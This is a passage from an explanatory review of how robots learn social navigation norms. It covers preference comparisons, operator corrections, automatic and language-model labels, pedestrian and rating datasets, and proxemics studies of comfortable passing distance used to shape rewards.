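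Both can be true because people can rate several robots as acceptable but must pick a favourite when ranking them. The separate clips also marked collisions with pedestrians, while the ranking clips did not. A tuner with unusual tastes can apparently still find settings that most people will put up with, perhaps because many norms rule out only the worst behaviour. Being broadly liked by strangers is not enough for a norm that selects one of several harmless options, such as which side to pass on.

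The researchers also fitted a reward, a weighted sum of the simulator's standard measurements, to the tuner's answers and optimised the planner for it. The robot then failed to reproduce the behaviour the tuner had chosen, and in one example it never reached its goal. The standard measurements could not describe "follow the crowd, then wait before crossing", even though twelve parameters were enough to produce it.

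### Answers in other forms

More recent systems often use the robot's own camera, and many learn from answers to questions other than which of two clips is better. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) started from SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots around the University of Texas campus in Austin. Annotators labelled about 107,000 camera frames by answering five yes-or-no questions. Four were about whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and the fifth was about whether it was in danger or driving badly. Each answer applied to later frames until the annotator saw a meaningful change in the scene, so annotators made far fewer separate judgments than there were frames.

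A formula turns these answers into a ranking of 25 possible commands (five speeds combined with five rates of turning) around the one the driver gave. It scores a command lower the further it is from the driver's. The yes-or-no answers adjust the scores so that a direction marked as preferred receives at least 95% of the weight. If the annotator reports danger, the formula starts from a corrected command instead, usually a slower one with a sharp turn. The researchers then fit a reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of 25 commands, then the best of the remaining 24, and so on.

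SCAND consists almost entirely of good driving, so Seneviratne and colleagues added 33,000 frames, mostly from drives they stopped before a collision. They tested the robot ten times each at a crossing with pedestrians, on a dimly lit pavement and in a hallway with glass walls. The best policy trained on the learned reward reached its goal in 80%, 90% and 80% of runs. With a hand-written reward, the same algorithm succeeded in 50%, 10% and 0%, even though that reward used a laser scanner.

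These are large differences, but arrival, path length and closeness to a human-steered route are weak measures of how pedestrians saw the robot's behavior. The questions have the same limitation. "Can the robot turn left?" is about what is possible, and an annotator can answer it correctly without knowing what people on the pavement expect. The robot's manners probably came mostly from the drivers. The trained policies tended to pass people on the right, which is appropriate in Texas, but they would presumably do the same in Singapore, where the convention is to keep left. The robot also sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view, a problem that questions about manners would not fix.

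The same laboratory has since returned to comparisons, though not sparse ones. For *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) drew four trajectories on each of 187,920 images from SCAND, and eight raters compared every pair, giving 1.13 million answers, about 750 times as many as FAPL used. *CHOP* tests two ways of training a policy on these answers. One trains the policy to imitate the trajectory that won the most comparisons, and the other fits a Bradley–Terry reward and trains the policy to increase it. On held-out recordings, near-collisions fell by 49.7% with imitation and 53.1% with the reward, compared with a policy trained on the original driving. The gap was wider on a real four-legged robot, where collisions and interventions fell by 46.4% with imitation and 80.1% with the reward.

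For a robot that mostly needs to stop hitting things, knowing which option won a comparison may be nearly as useful as having a full reward model, at least on recordings. However, the robot cannot learn much about waiting from these comparisons or from other answers about still images.

FlowPilot-HP gets its comparison pairs from operator takeovers, without asking anyone questions. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, first trained a pavement robot to imitate about 300 hours of remote-controlled driving by 281 delivery robots. An operator then watched the trained robot and took over whenever its planned path looked unsafe or socially inappropriate. In each pair, the operator's correction counts as better than the robot's planned path. Training on these pairs, without a reward model, makes the policy more likely to choose the kind of movement the operator chose,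 while a penalty keeps it close to what it had already learned.

Humans supplied only about 13,000 frames of real-world corrections, or roughly 11 minutes at the camera's 20 frames per second. On 16 real routes totaling 2.8 km, the tuned robot needed 52.1% fewer interventions per unit of distance than the untuned one. The share of the distance driven under human control fell from 2.0% to 1.2%.

Operators supplied the corrections, and their takeovers were also the main measure of success, so the figures show that the robot came to suit the people supervising it. A pedestrian having to step off the kerb would affect the figures only if the operator noticed and minded enough to take over. In a takeover, unlike in an ordinary comparison, the human's option is always the better one, so any habit typical of human steering can look like part of what was preferred, even if it has nothing to do with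 manners.

For the simulated tests, He and colleagues replaced the operator with a program that took over when the robot strayed more than a metre from a reference route or came close to an accident. Tuning the system on the program's corrections raised the success rate from 42% to 55% and lowered the collision rate from 43% to 31%, but the robot left the pavement in 14% of trials, up from 1%. On real streets, the tuned system still got stuck in places where someone had to go first. In a narrow space shared with pedestrians and other robots, it stopped repeatedly until a person intervened.

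A person could also tell the robot what to do in ordinary language. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) pass the user's instruction to a chain of AI models. One model describes the scene from a camera image. A language model turns the instruction into a written rule for similar scenes, and another converts the relevant rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. As with the café robot, the policy takes the weights as an input, so it needs no retraining.

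Twenty-four people stated their wishes for pictures of rooms and then rated the rules that the language models produced from them. The better model's rules averaged 6.35 for interpretability on a seven-point scale. The participants never saw the robot follow their wishes. The researchers ran the driving tests separately, five times per condition. Asking for more distance raised the robot's average distance from people from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket.

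However, the weights did not act independently, so a user who complained about one thing would have changed several. In the kitchen, asking the robot to keep its distance also cut its average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s, which lengthened the trip from about 14 seconds to about 43. Asking for an efficient route shortened the path, but the robot again averaged 0.09 m/s and stayed almost as far from people as when asked to keep its distance.

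The method suits standing instructions better than requests made during an encounter. Describing the scene, updating the rules and setting the weights took about 19 seconds in total, and by then a pedestrian who had asked for more room would already have walked past. The method also records only one user's preferences, so the rater who prefers the left could have the robot pass everyone on the left.

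### Labels that no person gave

Several groups have replaced human raters entirely with programs to reduce human effort and make the answers more consistent. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the volume of human input a barrier to wider use of comparisons. Two of them knew the work involved from developing FAPL. A program can answer any number of questions, and a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same question. Human raters are less consistent, and the two people who labelled each image for *CHOP* agreed on 79.3% of their answers.

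How much time a program saves depends on the number of comparisons, so answering time is a serious argument against large collections but a rather weak one against sparse ones. If a comparison takes ten seconds, FAPL's 1,500 answers take a little over four hours, shared among ten people. At the same rate, the 1.13 million answers for *CHOP* would take more than 3,000 hours.

SPLC, the crowd-crossing method, used 2,000 automatic labels, which take little effort to collect. Each label is the probability that one of two clips is preferred. If only one clip contains a collision, the other gets 0.9. If collisions do not decide, the clip with more progress towards the goal gets 0.7, adjusted by at most 0.1 for the time each robot spent dangerously close to a pedestrian. That clip therefore always gets at least 0.6, even if its robot made only one centimetre more progress and spent the whole clip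 dangerously close to a pedestrian while the other robot kept clear of everybody.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with a hand-written one and with one fitted to human labels, using three algorithms that train a policy on stored drives. The figures are success rates over 500 simulated trials:

| Training algorithm | Hand-written reward | Reward from human labels | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
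| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With IQL the advantage over human labels is seven trials in 500, which could easily be chance. The other two differences are large. The researchers attribute them to the subjectivity of human annotators, but the test could hardly have favoured the human labels, because it recorded arrivals, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to the criteria in the labelling rule. If the human raters had rewarded a robot for hanging back to let someone through, the table would show only that it arrived later. The result supports the rule as a way of training robots to arrive without collisions, but not the claim that it quantifies "broad social norms", because the only norms in the labels or the test were not hitting people and, to a slight extent, not crowding them.

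Any fixed labeling rule can still return only the norms its author put in. Because the rule is consistent, a reward model can fit its labels almost perfectly, which makes a missing norm harder to notice. Automatic labels are useful, however, for checking whether a learning method recovers a known reward, as in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*.

Language models complicate the objection because they were trained on a great deal of text that the engineer has not read, but much depends on how they are prompted. *MAPL* (2026), a method for teaching legged robots to walk, uses a language model to compare trajectories. The prompt tells the model to give accuracy in forward speed three times the weight of accuracy in turning, and to consider the robot's gait only when both are already very close to the target. A model that follows these instructions is applying a formula,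 which could be calculated directly with much less computation.

In *PrefCLM*, several language models, or several runs of one, receive a description of the task and an outline of the robot's software, and each writes a program that scores whole trajectories. The programs differ in what they measure and how they weigh it. To combine their judgments of two trajectories, A and B, Wang and colleagues split each program's vote into a belief that A is better, a belief that B is better and an undecided part, which grows as the two scores get closer.

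Suppose a program gives A 6 points and B 4, and the undecided part may be at most one half. The formula then assigns 0.36 to A, 0.24 to B and 0.40 to neither. If a second program produces the same scores, the combination rule raises the belief in A to about 0.50 and shrinks the undecided part to 0.19. This is sensible if the two programs' errors are independent, but programs written by the same language model tend to share its errors. If the model is wrong about how people pass each other, generating more programs from it will make the label more confident without making it more accurate.

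On standard simulated tasks, this set of programs did about as well as scoring rules that experts had written by hand. In a study with ten people and a real robot, users could also comment on the behaviour, and the programs changed accordingly. This made the users more satisfied, but their satisfaction again reflects what individuals like. These results don't show whether a language model can predict what people expect in a particular corridor. Its training data may well include the fact that Germans keep right, but hardly anyone has written about local customs such as who waits by the trolley on the third floor of a particular building.

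In an optional step of *PrefCLM*, an expert compares a few pilot pairs, and only the programs that agree with her closely enough label the rest. People who use the corridor could take the expert's place. If they answered 30 comparisons, a program guessing at random would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching 24 or more of their answers. A few dozen human answers could therefore weed out most of the bad programs, but they could not supply a norm that none of the programs contained.

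## What recorded and rated robot drives can teach

Before asking people new questions, engineers can use published datasets, which include many hours of recorded human and robot movement and thousands of human ratings. If these datasets contained the norms for sharing a corridor, a robot could learn most of them from the data, and raters would only have to settle the rest. Some datasets show people walking, some show people steering a robot, and some record what people thought of a robot. They differ considerably in what an engineer can infer from them about a norm.

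### Recordings of pedestrians

Recordings of pedestrians show what people do, usually without any robot nearby. Two classic examples, ETH and UCY, last 25 and 20 minutes and contain less social behaviour than one might expect. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found that leading prediction models used only the person's own past path on standard benchmarks of this kind, probably because most pedestrians in the recordings just keep walking, which requires no norm. On a task with richer interactions, the models did make some use of information about other people.

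For *THÖR-MAGNI*, Schreiter, Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 participants for 3.5 hours in a laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, using a setup designed to make people get in each other's way. At each of seven points in the room, participants drew a card with their next destination, and tables and robots blocked the direct routes. The researchers recorded the room with and without floor markings and a one-way passage, and they drove a robot either like an ordinary wheeled vehicle or in a mode that let it slide sideways.

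This design can show whether a change affects how people walk, but not whether they mind it. Someone who gives a robot a wide berth may be afraid of it or may just have plenty of room. *PeRoI* (2025) also labels pedestrians' responses to robots as avoidance, neutral or attraction, though "avoidance" still describes a path rather than an opinion. It has 142 hours of recordings, but only about 16% of its 18,669 trajectories involve an encounter with a robot.

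### One acceptable act at a time

In a demonstration, someone has at least tried to behave properly. The best-known example with robots is the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022), the Texas collection used in *HALO* and *CHOP*. Four people, including two of the researchers, steered a wheeled robot and a four-legged one around the campus and recorded 138 trajectories totaling 8.7 hours.

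Suppose a demonstrator passes a pedestrian on the right, leaving 1.2 m of clearance. This is evidence that such a pass is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether 0.8 m would have been rude or whether passing on the left would have been just as good. A program that imitates the drive by minimising its distance from the recorded path treats 0.8 m and 1.6 m as equally large errors, even though the pedestrian may object to only one of them.

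Karnan and colleagues tested whether there is more than one way to drive acceptably. They took 16 drives by two demonstrators along the same road and trained a network on 12 of them to recognise who was steering. Given ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick commands from the other four drives, the network identified the driver correctly 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that more than one socially compliant strategy exists.

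The conclusion is plausible, but the test only partly supports it. The network may have recognised how someone handles a joystick, or the crowds on a particular day, rather than a different way of treating pedestrians. The researchers also had no verdicts from the pedestrians, so they had to assume that all the demonstrations were compliant to conclude that both ways were acceptable. If they are right, simple imitation has a problem, because when one demonstrator passes on the left and the other on the right, the average of their paths leads straight into the pedestrian.

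Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, counted a planned path as socially compliant if its largest gap from the demonstrated path stayed below a threshold. An ordinary planner that treats people as obstacles passed this test in more than 80% of the situations in SCAND. The same planner with an added "social layer", which makes it keep further away from people, passed in only about 60%.

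The social layer may have made unnecessary detours, or it may have chosen other routes that pedestrians would have liked just as well. The measure cannot distinguish the two, a limitation Karnan acknowledges. Karnan also asked people directly, and their ratings of imitation were mixed. In the original trial with 14 participants, a policy copied from SCAND scored 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance, compared with 2.86 for the ordinary planner. In a later trial where a wheeled robot met people at an intersection, the copied policy scored 2.49 and the ordinary planner 3.98. Imitation seems to work for simple encounters like those in the recordings but to be less reliable elsewhere.

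People can also demonstrate without a robot. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023) presents MuSoHu, about 20 hours of walks by 13 people wearing a helmet fitted with robot sensors. Wearers walked many routes three times, casually, normally and in a rush, so the recordings can show how hurry changes speed and distance. The helmet also avoids a weakness of SCAND, in which the demonstrator walked about two metres behind the robot, so pedestrians may have reacted to both. But without a robot, MuSoHu shows how people make room for a person. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether robots should move as humans do.

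### Learning from bad behaviour

Recordings of a robot behaving badly can supply some of what good demonstrations lack. For *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) let a robot drive itself around offices for 75 hours and recorded more than 4,000 encounters with people. For half of the data, they used a policy trained to approach people. Those drives are poor examples to imitate, but they show how pedestrians react when a robot comes close.

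Hirose and colleagues used the recordings to train a model that predicts a pedestrian's path from the robot's movements. They then trained a new policy to keep the following cost small, along with the usual costs for collisions and failing to make progress:

J = (1/N) · Σ (h_stop − h_move)²

Here h_stop is the pedestrian's predicted position if the robot stops where it is, h_move is her predicted position if the robot carries out its plan, and the sum runs over the next N moments. The cost is zero if she would walk the same way in both cases. Another term penalises the robot for entering her personal space, which the researchers set at 0.45 m.

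In 15 test drives, this robot hit pedestrians once, while a planner without the two social terms hit them 20 times. When the researchers trained it only on the half of the data in which the robot had not sought people out, it hit pedestrians eight times, so including the bad behaviour in the training data helped. Seventeen people, mostly students, also rated the final version highest on all four questions.

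However, the engineers chose the norm itself, that a robot should not disturb anyone's path. That is a reasonable default, but people in a corridor often adjust to each other without resentment. Under this rule, a pedestrian who takes half a step aside counts as disturbed even if she thinks that is fair. The recordings taught the robot how to follow the rule, but finding out whether people want the rule would require a different kind of data.

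### From drawings to whole drives

Human scores are evidence of what people want, but their value depends on what raters see and are told to do. For *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) collected 9,280 scores from 12 people in Spain. Raters saw a static drawing of a robot in a room with people and objects, and gave a score on a slider from 0 ("unacceptable") to 100 ("perfect").

Manso and colleagues encouraged raters to express their own feelings but also gave them guidelines, including that a robot disturbs people more the closer it is and that closer distances are acceptable in small, crowded rooms. If a model trained on these scores predicts that people dislike closeness, the guidelines may be part of the reason. *StARS* (2026) still uses the dataset to model how opinions of appropriate behaviour differ from person to person.

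Two years later, Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021) added movement in *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*. Their collection, SocNav2, has 13,406 four-second clips from a simulator. Six raters scored the last second of each clip against two statements: that the robot does not disturb anyone, and that it moves efficiently towards its goal without disturbing anyone.

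The researchers measured how consistently raters answered when they saw the same clip again, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 to 0.88 for questions about disturbance, but 0.71 to 0.76 when the question also involved efficiency. People seem to know fairly well whether a robot is bothering someone, but are less sure how much disturbance its progress justifies. The weight λ in the formula of Mavrogiannis and colleagues sets this trade-off.

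Neither collection covers a whole encounter. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, therefore asked people to score complete drives. Their collection, SocNavData2026, began with 4,427 trajectories, of which 4,245 came from simulators and 182 from real robots. They expanded it to 7,472 by adding versions with some or all of the walls removed.

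Raters watched each drive from above and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". They also read a randomly chosen description of the robot's task, such as carrying samples of a deadly virus or looking for a fire extinguisher. The same drive can deserve different scores depending on the task, since people may forgive a robot for rushing past them if there is a fire.

Forty-nine people scored 6,481 trajectories, but the researchers kept only 22 raters and their 4,402 scored trajectories. Each survey included 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers first removed the 15 people who had not answered all the control questions. They then averaged the control answers of raters whose repeated scores agreed with a kappa above 0.4, and used the result as the group's opinion. Finally, they removed anyone whose own repeated answers agreed below 0.1 or whose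 agreement with the group was below 0.2. These two tests removed 12 more people. Eight failed the first and six failed the second, so two presumably failed both.

These thresholds are lenient, and it makes sense to remove people who answer at random. But the second test would also remove a careful rater who consistently follows a different norm, and every result below describes agreement with the raters who passed.

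### What the scores follow

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used the human scores to train a model, known as a learned metric, that rates a whole trajectory. They called it SN26. A neural network processes data from the drive step by step, including the robot's position and speed, its distances to people and objects, and any collisions. A language model converts the task description into ten numbers that represent factors such as the task's urgency and how far bumping into a human would be justified.

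On 211 trajectories held back from training, SN26's ratings differed from the human scores by 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also calculated how closely SN26 and various simpler measures followed the scores:

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
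| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |

SN26 does far better than the other measures, but it was trained on human scores and takes most of those measures as inputs. It would be fairer to compare it with a simple weighted sum of those measures, fitted to the same scores. The task descriptions contributed little. Removing any one group of numbers derived from them raised the average error from 0.160 to at most 0.165, whereas removing the information about collisions raised it to 0.190.

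The most interesting row is the last. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities. The Spearman correlation compares only their rank orders, so it is high whenever one tends to rise with the other, however unevenly. By the first measure, clearance has nothing to do with the scores. By the second, it does about as well as any of the simple measures. Six invented drives show how this can happen:

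| Clearance | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The first few decimetres of distance from people affect the ratings a lot, but further distance hardly matters. This flattening lowers the Pearson correlation only moderately, to 0.84 for the first five drives. The sixth robot stayed 5 m away from everyone, perhaps because it never started moving, and raters disliked it for that. Including it lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.01, while the Spearman correlation is still 0.43.

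The real scores may well have a similar shape, in which getting close to people lowers the score, ample distance has no effect, and a robot that stays very far away has often failed at something else. The data provide some support for this. The share of time a robot spent too close to people had a Spearman correlation of −0.42 with the scores when "too close" meant 0.4 m, but only −0.25 when it meant 0.8 m. A few odd values could also be responsible, such as whatever distance the software records for an empty room. Either way, these scores don't support a reward that adds a fixed number of points for every metre of clearance, like the one in the corridor example.

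Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, studied the same question using only real robots. They recorded 24 runs of a wheeled robot, three in each of eight situations, such as passing someone in a corridor, overtaking, and turning a blind corner. The three runs in each situation used different controller settings. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched animations of the runs from above and scored them from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted to avoid people.

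The researchers compared these answers with eleven computed measures. The measures that best matched human judgement were time spent in the "intimate" zone immediately around a person, average distance to the nearest person, time to the goal and the robot's average speed. Speed was related only to how early the robot seemed to avoid people, not to friendliness. Path length was of little use, as was "social work", which adds up the "social forces" between the robot and pedestrians. Total turning did not reflect smoothness, although the researchers had expected it to.

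Distance did better here than in SocNavData2026, possibly because Trepella and colleagues rescaled each measure within a situation, so each run was compared only with the other two in the same room. But there were only 24 runs. The researchers also grouped the runs by their computed measures and checked whether the groups matched those based on human scores. With all eleven measures, the match was no better than chance (−0.04, where 1 is perfect). The best subset reached 0.54, but it was chosen from 2,047 combinations tried on the same 24 runs, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

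The scores may also conflate keeping a distance with driving smoothly, because some controllers that were set up to keep away from people may have driven more smoothly too. Even so, distance is still a common proxy for manners. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) defines "social compliance" by the time a robot spends in zones close to people, and counts only the drives in which the robot reached its goal.

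### Scores or comparisons

When engineers can collect only a few hundred answers, scores give them more information than comparisons. Scoring ten clips puts 45 pairs in order, and clips from different rooms can share a scale. Raters can also use a score to mark a clip as unacceptable. In a comparison, a rater shown two rude passes must choose one as better, and because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, the robot never learns that both were unacceptable. This is a serious weakness of comparisons for norms that are mostly prohibitions.

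Scores are less reliable when clips differ only slightly, because people use the slider differently. In *SocNav1*, three raters scored the same 500 scenes, and one stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the other two. Across all scenes with more than one score, the typical spread was about 9 points out of 100. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, two clips that really differ by 5 points will be ranked in the wrong order about 35% of the time, compared with about 6% for clips that differ by 20 points. A rater who sees both clips side by side can still make mistakes, but her general harshness affects both clips equally.

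Researchers have defended scores on other grounds. Trepella and colleagues wanted each run judged independently, to avoid bias from ranking runs against each other. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues chose a slider because they valued sensitivity to small differences over getting the same answer twice. But sensitivity is of limited use if the small differences disappear on a second viewing. It would be sensible to use scores to find out which behaviour is unacceptable, and comparisons to choose among the acceptable options.

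In both methods, raters usually watch the robot on a screen. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that an animation leaves out the feeling of sharing a space with the robot. *Bi3* (2026) comes closer to capturing that feeling, with impressions from 74 people in the United States and France who walked around a confined laboratory with robots running five controllers.

### Norms that hardly vary in the data

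Most of these collections contain many different distances, so they are a good starting point for learning about clearance, but they are much less helpful for learning which side to pass on. SCAND comes from one city, and Karnan and colleagues warn that it may reflect the local habit of keeping right. The recordings by Marpally and colleagues cover more places. Among the scored collections, SocNav1, SocNav2 and SN26 all add mirror images of their scenes, with the original scores, to enlarge the training data, which removes any difference between left and right. If raters gave 0.8 to a pass on the right and 0.6 to the same pass on the left, a model trained on both versions would learn 0.7 for each. Collecting more scores would not restore the difference if they were mirrored too.

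Yielding is rare in the recordings. Only 15 of SCAND's 138 trajectories carry the label "narrow doorway", which in SCAND means the robot waits for a human to open the door. MuSoHu has five labels for waiting in line. *MUSON* (2025) adds recommended actions and explanations to MuSoHu's recordings but treats each image separately, so it leaves out who arrived first. Among the rated clips, SocNav2 includes some in which an operator stopped the robot to let people through, but raters scored only one second of each. In SocNavData2026, the robot's only task is to reach a destination.

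Legibility is how soon a stranger in the corridor would guess where the robot is heading. These ratings cannot measure it either, because the raters already knew the goal. Trepella and colleagues explained the robot's task before each animation, and SocNav2 displays the goal in the room.

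## Personal space

Researchers have measured clearance far more often than yielding or legibility. They usually start from the idea of personal space, the area around a person in which somebody else's presence makes her uncomfortable. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward T. Hall founded proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from each other, and divided the space around a person into four zones:

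| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.45 m | embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | meetings at arm's length |
| Social | 1.2 to about 3.6 m | ordinary conversation |
| Public | beyond 3.6 m | public speaking |

Hall relied on observations and interviews, mostly with middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States. He acknowledged that the distances depend heavily on the individual and the culture, and a later study in 42 countries confirmed the differences between cultures.

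Hall's zones describe people who are interacting with each other, whereas most people in a corridor are not interacting with the robot. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) cites earlier observations that pedestrians avoiding each other typically keep about 0.75 m apart at the closest point, which is well inside the personal zone. If an engineer set the minimum clearance at 1.2 m, a robot and a pedestrian who are each half a metre wide could pass only in corridors wider than 2.2 m.

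Hall drew his zones as circles. As Mavrogiannis and colleagues recount, Hayduk and later Kirby proposed an egg shape, because pedestrians value the space in front of them more than the space beside or behind them. Other researchers found that people want more room behind them, while *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports an almost perfect circle of about 1 m.

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) tested the shape of personal space in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* by driving robots past people who were standing still. Twenty people rated the humanoid robot Pepper and 21 rated an industrial vehicle, both moving at 0.35 m/s. People found passes behind their backs less comfortable than passes in front, especially with the humanoid. This seems to contradict the egg shape, which is larger in front, but a walker needs the space ahead free because she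 is about to step into it. Someone standing still can watch what happens in front of her but has to guess what is happening behind.

### How close people let a robot come

Early experiments tested which characteristics of people and robots affect the distance between them. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, had 30 people walk up to a robot and let it drive up to them. Those with experience of pets or robots stayed closer to it. When the robot's head pointed at their faces instead of their legs, women kept further away and men came closer.

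Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-robot proxemics*, varied how likeable a humanoid robot was and whether it looked at people. Participants who disliked the robot stayed farther away when it looked at them more, but its gaze made no difference to those who liked it. Moujahid, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Come Closer*, found that people stood closer to an introverted robot receptionist than to an extroverted one.

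Such effects are hard to turn into a rule. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports that Leichtmann and Nitsch's meta-analysis of the experiments found varied methods and many inconsistencies. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which gender, the robot's general type of appearance and who approached whom had small or inconsistent effects. Distance itself, speed, crowding and the robot's reach are more promising features for a reward function.

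*The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed measurements of distance. Thirty-two people walked along a corridor 2.2 m wide while a Pepper robot approached and passed them at one of nine distances from 0.5 to 1.3 m, measured from centre to centre. Average comfort on a seven-point scale rose from 4.12 at 0.5 m to 6.65 at 1.1 m. From 0.9 m onwards, another ten centimetres made no significant difference to comfort.

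In a second experiment, 21 people rated an industrial robot at speeds of up to 1.7 m/s. Higher speeds made them less comfortable. They also rated being overtaken lower than meeting the robot head-on, with averages of 4.55 and 5.51. The robot overtook people only at the two highest speeds, but overtaking still scored lower than head-on encounters at the same robot speeds.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, sent a robot towards 32 volunteers in a hallway at either 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. Comfort rose steeply with distance around 0.5 m and then flattened. It was slightly more closely related to the shortest projected time to a collision (0.27, where 1 is the maximum) than to the smallest distance (0.22).

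These relations are too weak to predict how one person will feel about one pass. When the researchers combined six measures, they correctly classified 96 of 145 passes as comfortable or uncomfortable, one more than they would have by calling every pass comfortable.

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues compared how close pedestrians came to robots and to each other in recordings made outside the laboratory in Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. In the SCAND recordings, whose robots include the four-legged Spot, pedestrians in uncrowded places left up to 0.23 m more room around the robot than around other people. The difference shrank to 0.05 m in the densest crowds. The difference was small and inconsistent around a robot at Stanford that mostly stood still.

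In the Swiss recordings, clearance grew by about 0.4 m for each additional metre per second of robot speed, and by half as much in dense crowds. Part of the extra room in SCAND may have been for the operator behind the robot. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which Jafari and colleagues summarise, people kept further away from a four-legged robot when it moved sideways or gazed at them.

People may want more distance from a humanoid robot when its arms are stretched forward. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it when the distance was no longer comfortable. With the robot's arms down, the average stopping distance, measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair, was 0.62 m in a narrow room and 0.66 m in a wider one. With its arms stretched forward, the average was about 0.98 m in both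 rooms.

The difference is 31 to 36 cm, but the outstretched hands reached 45 cm in front of the torso, so people let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the torso come. Gao and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the effect of the extra reach from any reaction to the posture. Still, a reward should measure clearance from the robot's nearest part, including anything it is carrying.

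Distance may matter much less once people are talking to a robot. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 seated people chatted with Ameca, a stationary humanoid 1.87 m tall. Average comfort was 8.32 out of 10 at 2 m and 7.64 at 0.5 m, though individual ratings at 0.5 m ranged from 2.83 to 9.83. Everyone started at 2 m and moved closer in steps, so participants may have got used to the robot, which would hide part of the effect of distance.

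### A reward that levels off

Neggers and colleagues describe their corridor results with a curve that rises and then flattens:

C(d) = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort, d is the distance between centres, a sets the height of the curve and σ sets its width. Their fit gives a = 5.71 and σ of about 0.39 m, with σ averaged over the orders in which people experienced the distances. For Pepper and a pedestrian, the distance between centres is about 0.44 m more than the clearance.

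The earlier corridor example used a linear reward of 3 points per metre of clearance, minus half a point per second. Suppose that the robot can now choose among four passes, and that wider ones take longer. The last column replaces the 3 points per metre with the comfort curve:

| Clearance | Time | Comfort from the curve | Linear reward | Levelling reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 9 s | 5.77 | −3.6 | 1.27 |
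| 0.6 m | 10 s | 6.55 | −3.2 | 1.55 |
| 1.2 m | 12 s | 6.71 | −2.4 | 0.71 |
| 2.4 m | 15 s | 6.71 | −0.3 | −0.79 |

With the linear reward, the robot takes the widest pass, as in the earlier large-hall example. With the levelling reward, it passes at 0.6 m, because more clearance would add almost nothing to the reward. The value of half a point per second is arbitrary in both cases. The flat part of the curve is also partly an assumption, since the measurements end at a clearance of about 0.86 m. Neggers and colleagues chose a formula that levels off because the dip in comfort at the largest distances was small and not significant.

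Raters can give perfectly sensible answers and still leave an engineer with the linear reward. Suppose they see pairs in which both passes take equally long. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards predict how often raters choose the wider pass:

| Pair | Linear reward | Levelling reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m or 0.6 m | 71% | 69% |
| 0.6 m or 1.2 m | 86% | 54% |
| 1.2 m or 2.4 m | 97% | 50% |

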